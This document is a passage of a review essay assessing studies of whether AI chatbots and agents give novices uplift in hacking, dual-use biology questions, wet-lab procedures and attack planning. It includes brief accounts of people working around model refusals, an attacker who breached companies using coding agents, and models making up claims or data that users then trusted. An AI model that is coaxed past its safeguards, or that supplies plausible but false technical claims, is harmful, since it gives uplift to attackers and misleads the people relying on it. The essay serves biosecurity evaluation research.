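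Individual cases show that an unskilled person can now rely on an agent for most of the expertise an attack requires. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who gave mostly vague instructions while the agents supplied much of the technical knowledge he appeared to lack.

### Knowing whether the agent succeeded

Hacking challenges suit agents unusually well because the flag shows whether an attempt has worked, so neither the agent nor the user has to judge the result. On tasks without such a signal, a novice can finish with a wrong result and not notice.

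Ma and colleagues gave their 20 professionals a task of this kind, with half an hour and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The participants had to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company, using data that did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent made up the missing outcomes from the same variables it then used to predict them, so the resulting accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw. Participants who delegated more were also more likely to submit invalid solutions.

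Programming falls in between, since people can test whether code runs but may need to change it later. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people with a coding agent completed an initial task more accurately than people without one. The novices among them submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. When participants then had to extend the code, those who had used an agent did little better than those who had not. The agents had given them better code to start from, but people found it harder to build on code they did not understand.

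Breaking into a real system resembles both kinds of task in some ways. An attacker can usually tell whether they have gained access, much as a player can tell whether a flag is correct, but it is harder to tell whether the defenders have noticed. Nobody was defending the systems in RAND's challenges, and Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include people who can detect and respond to attacks. Such tests would also better measure the value of a user's own expertise, because an agent could appear to be making progress while the defenders were already shutting it out.

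## Novices answering biosecurity questions at a computer

Biology questions, unlike hacking challenges, have no flag to confirm a correct answer, so a novice has to decide whether to believe the chatbot. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI helps novices in this position. The researchers, mostly from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, used eight sets of computer-based tasks on laboratory methods, troubleshooting and biological design.

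### Two groups and two designs

Ten people, mostly with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between using only the internet and also using several language models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. This within-participant design compares each person's results with and without the models, so differences in talent matter less. However, someone who learns biology from a chatbot on one question may use that knowledge on the next question without the chatbot, and this carry-over would make AI look less useful than it is.

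Another 47 people, with science or engineering backgrounds and some Python experience, took the coding and design tasks. Most did a single task, either with AI or without it. This between-participant design avoids carry-over, but with only about 15 people per task, one group could easily be more able than the other by chance.

Participants had up to 90 minutes for most multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Every half hour they submitted their best answer so far and said how confident they were.

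The participants were new to biology, but some had experience with prompt engineering or testing language models. People new to both biology and AI might gain less. At least one participant also mentioned past laboratory work, so "novice" was a loose category here too.

### What an odds ratio of 4.16 means

AI raised overall accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

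$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At 5% accuracy, the odds of a correct answer are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%. Novices with AI were therefore right about three and a half times as often as novices without it. That figure is close to the odds ratio only because correct answers were rare. If novices had started at 50%, the same odds ratio would have raised their accuracy to 81%, or 1.6 times as high.

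The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. If accuracy without AI is 5%, that range corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% with AI.

*Novice Uplift?*, a critical essay drafted with help from chatbots, objects that 17% is still a poor score. That is true, but the marking was strict. In three of the task sets, each question lists several statements, and people get credit only if they select every correct statement and no others. Each of these questions therefore works like the chain in the earlier six-step example.

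Novices' scores on one of these sets, the Virology Capabilities Test, rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. If every question had six statements and people judged each one independently, they would need to judge 61% of statements correctly for the first score and 81% for the second. A moderate improvement in judgement can therefore produce a fivefold rise in the score. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many selections a person would have to change to reach the right answer. The AI group was closer at every check-in, so the gain does not depend on the all-or-nothing marking.

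### Novices with AI and experts without it

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four task sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The table shows two of those three and the one on which the experts did better. The last column gives the best result in the *Beam Model Technical Report* among 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Those models answered only text questions, some from later versions of the tests, so the comparison with people is approximate.

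| Task set | Novices with AI | Experts with internet only | Best open-weight model alone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22.2% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% | 61.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% | 59.3% |

Experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The scores of novices without AI barely improved with more time, but experts know where to look and might have made better use of an extra hour. However, experts also had an advantage because, on at least the pathogen and molecular biology tests, they answered questions matched to their own specialties, according to the Beam report.

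No expert in this comparison had AI, so the study cannot show whether novices or experts gain more from it. With a chatbot, the experts might have scored 35% on the virology test, a smaller gain than the novices', or 60%, a larger one. The result does show that AI can make up for missing training on these questions.

On several task sets, the AI group kept improving while the control group did not. Scale AI reports in its own summary of the study that the AI group's advantage often grew the longer people worked. This goes against one prediction from the teaching research, that the advantage should be largest at the start and then narrow.

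The control group's notes suggest this was because many people without AI got stuck before they could begin to learn. One found the available sources far too complex to understand, and another watched a whole video course to grasp a single tool.

### Did the explanations help?

After each task, participants with AI chose the most useful kind of help it had given them. Conceptual explanations came first at 35%, then finding information at 25%, while only 12% chose error detection. One would expect this pattern if stepwise explanations were responsible for the gain.

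Zhang and colleagues instead suggest, based on participants' written responses, that error correction may account for more of the improvement than explanation does. A language model labelled what people had done in each response, without information about which group they were in. The researchers estimated that AI increased the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error by 37 percentage points, but it made no detectable difference to how often people explained their own reasoning.

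The labels cannot really support that conclusion. The explanation label applies only when participants write out their own reasoning, so it excludes someone who read a clear explanation from the chatbot, understood it and chose the right answer without writing down why. Participants with AI may also have corrected more errors partly because the AI gave them more to correct.

The estimates are also uncertain. The interval for error correction runs from 6 to 67 points. In the unadjusted figures, the error-correction label appears at least once for 17% of participants with AI and 10% of those without. For feeling overwhelmed, the statistical model estimates an increase of 40 points with AI, while the unadjusted figures show a decrease, from 21% without AI to 10% with it. Zhang and colleagues present the unadjusted figures only as description, but a result that changes direction with the method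 of analysis is weak evidence about how people worked.

Responses written with AI were 38 words longer on average than those written without it and contained more step-by-step lists. The researchers suspect that people copied some of the text directly from the models. People with AI also described biological mechanisms more often, which could mean that they understood the mechanisms or that they pasted in the models' descriptions.

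### Learning or passing answers on

Scale AI claims in its summary that years of biology study can sometimes be "approximated in hours" with a language model. But the novices approximated only an expert's test score. They took no later test without AI, so nobody knows what they learned.

Their own accounts differ. One participant on the pathogen test felt they were finding answers more than learning principles, and said that when stuck they relied on the model or moved on. Another, who worked on the long virology task, said that by the end they understood the system they were designing. About 81% of participants with AI asked it for direct answers and 77% asked it for explanations, so many must have done both. (These percentages fit a total of 77, although the study had only 57 participants, so they probably count some people once for each task set.)

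The alternating design can be used to look for learning. If the ten people in the first group were learning biology, their scores on questions without AI should have risen over the two months. Comparing their early and late answers to those questions, adjusted for difficulty, would be an easy first check.

### Scoring below the model

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing the model alone for comparison. On the pathogen test, novices with AI scored 41.3% and the models alone averaged 41.1%, as would happen if novices simply submitted the models' answers. On other question sets, the novices did much worse than the models. They scored 25% on the molecular biology test, compared with 49% for a model alone, and 42% on LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, compared with 61%.

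Zhang and colleagues report that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but they don't quantify the correlation. Differences between questions may explain part of it, because people probably defer more when several models give the same answer, and such answers are more often right. Still, deferring should help anyone who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

Unwarranted doubt is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. If novices would get 5% right alone and replaced randomly chosen answers from the model with their own, they would have to replace more than half of them to fall from 49% to 25%. That seems like a lot for people who so often asked for the answer directly.

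Some of the loss probably came from how participants phrased their questions. When the models were tested alone, a standard prompt told them to select every correct statement. One participant noticed that a chatbot was selecting the best answer when the question required all the correct ones. Participants also used both stronger and weaker models, whereas the scores of 49% and 61% appear to come from the best model.

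Novices did clearly better than the models on one set, Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very hard questions from many fields. They scored 27.8%, against 21.1% for the best model and 10.7% for the average one. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. But 27.8% would match five correct answers out of 18, a result with a margin of error from about 12% to 51%. Some participants had also found the questions online, so the researchers stopped using the set early.

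The shortfall matters for misuse because it means the novices' scores understate what they could have handed in. A person who copied every answer from one of today's best open-weight models would probably beat both the assisted novices and the experts on all three tests in the table, even without understanding the subject.

Copying a model's answers works less well when a wrong answer has consequences. A confident mistake loses one mark on a test but could ruin every later step of a longer project. Participants with AI who reported complete confidence were right only about 45% of the time. This supports the prediction that novices struggle to spot errors in a model's steps, although equally confident participants without AI were right even less often, about 35% of the time.

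### When everyone had the key paper

AI produced no gain on one task set, Long-Form Virology, a six-part design problem. Participants with AI scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference small enough to be chance. Before they started, everyone received the published paper describing the method behind the task and had two hours to study it.

Zhang and colleagues think that giving participants the paper removed most of AI's benefit, because they only had to interpret it, not search the literature. One participant without AI likewise found this task more manageable than those that required more searching. On this view, much of AI's benefit elsewhere came from helping people find information rather than understand it.

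Another possible explanation, based on the teaching research, is that a chatbot's account of the method was redundant, even for novices. Both groups already had a paper that set out the complete method, much like a worked example. The models also didn't have the paper and had to find suitable literature themselves. One participant got generic suggestions until they asked a much more precise question.

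Refusals may also have affected the results. When the researchers ran four models on this task without human help, two refused most or all of the requests. Participants could switch models, but they may still have lost time. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the paper to half of the participants with AI and half of those without it. If AI helped only those without the paper, it would mainly be helping them find information.

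### Were the tasks dangerous enough?

*Novice Uplift?* also argues, too broadly, that Long-Form Virology was the only task set with real potential for misuse, so the others reveal little about biological weapons. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says the Virology Capabilities Test is much more informative about real danger than LAB-Bench, because it targets practical know-how relevant to creating animal pathogens. The Beam report says the pathogen test covers organisms that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. The criticism fits LAB-Bench and the general questions better.

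The essay's argument about safeguards is better supported. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' restrictions, and they conclude that safeguards hardly slow misuse. But most of the questions concern ordinary troubleshooting, and the virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a model has little reason to refuse them. The figure also counts everyone who did not mention a problem in their notes, including people who never met a restriction. The refusals on Long-Form Virology suggest that some safeguards did respond to more sensitive requests.

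The essay's complaint about the small and uneven sample is also fair. The same ten people answered all 206 questions in six of the eight task sets. Their answers can show that AI helped these ten, but are weaker evidence about novices in general. Scale AI paid most of them by the hour with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat, but also little reason to persist when working without AI. The gain on the virology test is too large for a lack of persistence to explain easily, but its exact size is uncertain.

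A much larger study found less benefit on a broader task. Gupta and colleagues had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. Among the 139 participants in biology, AI produced no material uplift, although the specialists rated 19% of the AI-assisted work as expert-level instruction or better.

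The finding of "no material uplift" is compatible with some gain, because an improvement counted only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. The participants had also taken at least one college biology course, so they may have had less to gain than Zhang and colleagues' English and film graduates, and they used a different model. But the tasks probably explain some of the difference between the results. A novice answering a test question already knows what to ask the chatbot, while someone writing a plan has to work out which questions matter and whether the answers fit together.

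Carrying out a plan takes more than answering questions at a computer, and in the laboratory trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, AI did not significantly raise the share of novices who finished the work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes a case that neither question-answering studies nor laboratory trials cover, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice's lack of manual skill would then matter much less, and errors in the design would matter more unless the people running the laboratory caught them.

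## Novices carrying out laboratory work

A person carrying out a laboratory procedure has to handle the equipment as well as understand the steps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives the full results of Active Site's trial with 153 novices, the largest public test of whether chatbots help with laboratory work. From June to August 2025, the novices worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions.

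Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots. The researchers then gave 76 people internet access alone and let another 77 also use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the filters cannot explain the result.

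The five tasks used low-risk materials to simulate parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were pipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid) and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Participants knew what they had to produce, but they had to find a procedure themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, so there was a lot a chatbot could explain.

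### Nine people out of 153

Only nine people finished all three core tasks, four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is weak evidence about whether AI helped, because two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At those rates, a trial of 150 people would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The actual rates were much lower. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

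Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that more people finished the individual tasks. Each task also had an intermediate mark, and the researchers report how many people reached it for every task except pipetting.

| Task | Reached intermediate mark, without / with AI | Finished, without / with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | – | 78% / 82% |
| Growing cells | 64% / 75% | 55% / 69% |
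| Joining DNA | 24% / 29% | 18% / 16% |
| Producing a virus | 13% / 13% | 12% / 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 9% / 18% | 7% / 10% |

The largest difference in completion rates was in growing cells, which 68.8% of people with AI finished, compared with 55.3% of those without it ($p = 0.059$, one-sided test for a benefit). This narrowly misses the usual cut-off of 0.05, and a two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would roughly double the p-value. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (80% against 63%), but people may drop out because their work is going badly, so the comparison that includes everyone is more reliable. The researchers also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests.

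People with AI were faster at this task. Half of the AI group had succeeded by about day 31, compared with about day 45 for half of the control group.

After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value if the model is right) of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was about 85%. Even the top of the interval is below the gain that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based questions.

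A few participants seem to have succeeded at nearly everything. If success at each core task had been unrelated to success at the others, only about 1% of the control group and 2% of the AI group would have finished all three. The actual rates were several times higher. This is partly because participants had to grow cells before they could produce a virus, but ability and persistence probably mattered too. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had almost twice the odds of succeeding at growing cells.

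### Getting further without finishing

Only nine people contributed a success to the main comparison, but everyone contributed to a measure of how far people got. The researchers split the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. (In its own summary, Active Site gives the figure as 16 of 17, apparently counting only the core tasks.)

Results at the 21 steps are not independent, because nobody can reach the fifth step of a task without passing the first four. A group that starts more tasks will therefore tend to lead at every later step too. The researchers allowed for this by analysing the furthest step each person reached in each task. They estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

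The extra progress still matters because most people ran out of time. Someone who has reached the fourth step after eight weeks will probably finish sooner than someone still on the second. This reasoning fails if AI doesn't help with what makes the last step hard. When joining DNA, people with AI were ahead at every step except the last, where they were slightly behind.

The trial gives mixed support to the prediction that AI helps most at the start. Between the intermediate mark and the finish, the AI group's lead narrowed in joining DNA and measuring RNA, but widened from 11 points to 14 in growing cells. The virus task doesn't help settle the question, because its two marks measured different things and some people finished without reaching the intermediate one. Changes of a few points could also be due to chance.

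Ordering materials for joining DNA gave a clearer sign of an early advantage. Participants with AI submitted their first request sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. This resembles the onboarding uplift in RAND's hacking trial, where a chatbot helped people get started but did not make them much better at the later steps.

### Instructions, videos and effort

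Participants had little trouble getting step-by-step instructions for growing cells, a standard procedure for which a chatbot could repeat a well-known worked solution. To join the DNA, they needed a plan for their particular pieces. The models had to solve this new problem before they could explain anything, and they often got it wrong. A novice had little chance of spotting the mistake.

This fits the prediction that novices gain less when the steps contain errors they cannot see. Participants could get feedback within a day from laboratory results on their assembled DNA, but a beginner who learns that the product is wrong may not know whether the plan or their own handling caused the problem.

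The results fit less well with the prediction that AI helps little with physical skills. The clearest gain was in growing cells. The researchers had expected this to be hard because people have to keep everything sterile and judge the cells by eye, but more than half of the control group managed it. Perhaps beginners mainly need to know what to do and in what order, and can learn enough of the handling by repetition.

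Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group may have split its votes among ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so this doesn't show that videos helped more than chatbots as a whole. The researchers suggest that demonstrations may show sterile technique and what healthy cells look like better than text. A video of a skilled person doing the work is also a kind of worked example.

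The AI group and the control group rated their tasks as about equally demanding. In the first week, the AI group rated mental demand at 5.3 on average and the control group at 5.2. In the last week, the ratings were 5.0 and 5.2. Cognitive load theory predicts that people given explanations will find the work less demanding. The similar ratings don't support the theory, but they don't refute it either, because people who find one task easier may move on to a harder one.

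Using AI more did not predict success. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. For growing cells, each additional standard deviation of use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73. People who are stuck also tend to ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

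The trial had no experts to compare with novices, and some critics think novices are the wrong people to study anyway. The researchers did check whether participants' prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on their success at growing cells. For each standard deviation of extra experience, the odds ratio for AI's benefit was about a third smaller, which is the direction expected from the teaching research. But the interval ranges from two-thirds smaller to about a third larger, so there may be no relationship.

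Participants also had a very narrow range of experience. On an experience scale from 0 to 30, the average score was between 4 and 5, and 84% of participants scored 10 or less. A comparison among people this similar would probably miss an expertise reversal even if one existed. AI also did not detectably help weaker reasoners more than stronger ones, although skill-levelling would imply that it should.

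### Plans that could not have worked

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND, re-examines the failures. It starts with the planning stage of joining DNA, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. They could do all of this at a computer, so poor manual skill could not explain their mistakes.

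The original researchers recorded that 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 finished, so it looked as though 44 people had a good plan but failed at the lab work.

But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces of DNA, including the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues went through the laboratory notebooks to find out which pieces each person had used in their last attempt.

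| Stage | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Finished | 12 |

So 31 of the 60 made their last attempt with a plan that would have failed however well they carried it out. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, or 41%. Under the original count, the success rate would have been 12 out of 56, or 21%.

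The 41% is probably a ceiling, as Rodriguez and colleagues suggest. People who chose a good plan may also have been more careful at the bench, and the others might have done worse than 41% even with the right plan. Someone could have started with a good plan, failed through poor handling, concluded that the plan was wrong and switched to a bad one. Because the notebook count uses the last attempt, that failure would be counted as a planning failure. With only 29 people, the margin of error is also wide, from about 26% to 59%.

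Still, planning errors could have changed the result substantially. If all 60 people had used a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have finished instead of 12. That would be 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the control group, and the trial would have looked like a success for AI on this task.

These figures cover only the AI group. The control group faced the same planning problem without a chatbot and finished slightly more often. If the control group chose unworkable plans as often as the AI group, the models' advice was no better than what people could find themselves, but it did no harm. If the control group chose better plans, the chatbots' advice made people's plans worse. The original finding that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates suggests the first possibility, but that measure turned out to be too lenient. Counting the control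 group's notebooks in the same way would help settle the question.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial and respond much better to poorly written prompts. The second improvement could matter more for the gap between novices and experts. Experts know how to describe a problem precisely, so a model that can work with a vague description mostly benefits people who can't. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial might find more uplift, but they tested the models' advice, not whether novices using it would succeed in a laboratory.

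### How long laboratory skills take to learn

Some people had read the original result as proof that tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down, still protects against misuse. Others said the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. The notebooks contain some evidence for both views. More than half of the people who ordered materials ended up with a bad plan, which better instructions could have fixed. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

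Even those 17 failures don't show that the missing skill was impossible to explain. A person who handles everything correctly can still fail because one step was poorly described, or because they lacked a tip that any laboratory worker could have given them in a sentence. Jia, Bostock and Mak point out in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term "tacit knowledge" covers very different obstacles. Some of it is expert judgement that could be written down but rarely is, some is muscle memory that has to come from practice, and some is know-how that exists only in a team whose members each know part of the work. A chatbot's explanation can supply the unwritten judgement if the model has learned it, but not the muscle memory.

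Anthropic suggested that advanced models might become a source of "otherwise tacit and inaccessible knowledge", available when someone runs into difficulty.

Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
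| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to new conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

One team argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, so inexperience offers less protection than many people assume. The team based its estimates on its members' combined experience of about 60 years in laboratories, not on an experiment.

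For the easier tasks, the ranking agrees reasonably well with the trial. Half of the control group passed the pipetting test within about three days without a teacher or a chatbot, which is faster than Jia and colleagues would have guessed. Just over half learned to grow cells within eight weeks. The low success rates on the other tasks are harder to compare with the ranking, because those tasks combine handling with planning and some became available only later in the trial.

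Jia and colleagues also point to the 131,500 people who received biology degrees in the United States in 2022, and to the thousands of students, some still at school, who enter an annual contest in engineering living things. This shows that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. It is weaker evidence about people working alone, since students usually have a teacher who notices their mistakes. In the trial, participants started with a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the tasks into one project. The researchers warn that success on the individual tasks does not mean someone could complete the whole project.

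Current models still fall short of experienced scientists on harder laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the LAB-Bench set of biology questions, tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from the records of working laboratories. Agents received the evidence available at the time and had to choose what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria.

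The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. Reilly and colleagues found that a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that a model had the necessary knowledge. Unlike most novices, an experienced biologist could give such a hint, so the expert might well gain more from the same model on this sort of problem. This is a guess, because the test involved no human users.

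Professional scientists seem to face a similar limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report in which Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### Smaller laboratory studies

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), gives more direct evidence of how novices react to long explanations. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology attempted a routine three-day procedure. Five had only the internet, and five also had ChatGPT with o1, an early reasoning model.

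On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had finished. The paper reports a total of three for the group without AI, but it describes only two people in that group succeeding, one on each attempt.

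Staff also helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word another prompt. The completion rates are therefore a poor measure of what people could do alone. This help could also have hidden some of the benefit of AI, because control participants who got stuck could get help from an expert.

The participants' comments are more useful than the counts. They said that o1's answers were often too detailed and that reading them slowed the work. According to the teaching research, redundant explanation should mainly burden people who already know the subject, but these participants were beginners. Even if they knew little biology, they may have wanted only the next instruction because they had a task to finish and no test to prepare for.

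In preliminary sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could talk and watch through a camera. Romero-Severson and colleagues had expected beginners to like this, but people found it distracting and went back to written instructions. The model also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. Even a complete novice could see that the button wasn't there. The bad plans for joining DNA were more harmful because they looked reasonable.

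Researchers at Los Alamos recommend splitting a procedure into segments, so that people can attempt each one even if they failed the one before. A segmented trial could distinguish between the two explanations for Active Site's result. Half of the novices would receive a correct plan before starting bench work, and the other half would make their own. If nearly everyone with a correct plan succeeded, bad instructions would be the main barrier. If most of them still failed, the main barrier would be handling or wrong advice in a later step.

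The UK government's AI Security Institute has reported more worrying results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that non-experts using AI are almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute also says that novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies.

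These findings may be consistent with the Active Site trial. The fivefold figure is for writing a procedure, where a model's knowledge should matter most. A person who writes a feasible procedure may still fail to carry it out. Novices' success with AI is also hard to interpret without knowing how many would have succeeded without it. In the Active Site trial, five people completed all the core tasks using only the internet.

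### What forecasters expected

Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the figures below, which are for finishing all three core tasks.

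| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts for both groups of novices. They expected 30% of those without AI to finish, more than four times the actual rate. People who have done this work for years may have forgotten how much there is to learn, which would be consistent with schema theory. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups of forecasters could be due to chance.

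Virologists also expected a larger absolute benefit than superforecasters did, but a smaller relative one. The virologists' medians imply a gain of ten percentage points, making success 1.3 times as likely. The superforecasters' medians imply a gain of eight points, which would double the chance of success.

After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change seems reasonable given how few people finished the tasks and how quickly the models were improving. The forecasters put the risk at 0.7% when asked to suppose that a 2026 trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it.

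Forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would finish in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before the notebook study, and Parry and colleagues note that AI's benchmark scores have tended to rise faster than most forecasters expect. The 7% forecast looks low if newer models now give novices a workable plan most of the time.

If 6.6% of the control group finished again, a new trial would need roughly 1,300 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 11%. The earlier trial, with 153 participants, cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and took a team of four more than a year.

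## Trained biologists planning with a chatbot

A trained biologist already has many of the laboratory skills that Active Site's novices lacked, so a chatbot would mainly help with the plan. In all the published trials with trained biologists, participants write a plan for carrying out a dangerous project, and specialists grade it. In the largest trial to test both experts and less experienced people, the experts seemed to gain more, the opposite of what the teaching research suggests.

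### Fifty experts and fifty students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of 50 people with biology PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4, a model now long out of date.

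Everyone answered five questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a session of up to five hours. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model. Accuracy measured whether an answer included the key steps, and completeness whether it included the details needed to carry them out.

| Average gain with GPT-4, in points | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
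| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

GPT-4 didn't make either group faster, and people who had it found the questions about as difficult as people who didn't.

None of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests. OpenAI says the result for total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else, but doesn't say whether this applies to both groups. The 0.63-point difference between the two groups' gains is even less certain. If participants' average accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, then with 25 people in each of the study's four arms, each gain would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points, and the difference between the gains would have a margin of about 1.2.

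OpenAI also gave the experts a more helpful model, a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with 1% of the experts', and students spent some of their time trying to get around the restrictions. The research version also wrote longer answers, which could raise a completeness score regardless of who was asking. In one example, it listed 18 items where the standard version listed 10.

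Other differences should have favoured the students. About half of them used language models every day, compared with very few of the experts. The students were also older and more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, so the students and experts were closer in knowledge than their labels suggest. OpenAI declines to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

The marking scheme may have helped the experts. Anyone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the question, because the early mistake would have made those steps useless. If GPT-4 supplied a correct later step, an expert who already knew the first step would get full credit for it, but a student who had missed the first step would get none.

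Both groups may already have had enough stepwise explanations. OpenAI found that step-by-step procedures and troubleshooting advice were easier to find online than it had expected.

### Outside their own subject

A RAND study from the same period, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), found no clear gain. Its 36 participants, who ranged from novices to experts, planned attacks in teams. Plans scored slightly lower with one language model than with the internet alone and slightly higher with another, but neither difference was significant. OpenAI suggests that its own result may have differed because it tested more people, individually and for a much shorter time, and because its experts had a model without refusals. RAND's participants used ordinary public models and complained about refusals.

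Esvelt's *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) is more informative about mistakes. Esvelt asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of a hypothetical type of organism they had not studied. Those with language models did slightly worse than those without, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the biologists with models believed claims the models had made up.

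A specialist in that subject might have rejected the same claims. These biologists had degrees but were novices at the task in Kalyuga's narrow sense. They could follow a technical argument but didn't know enough to notice a false premise in it.

### Eighteen ways to fail

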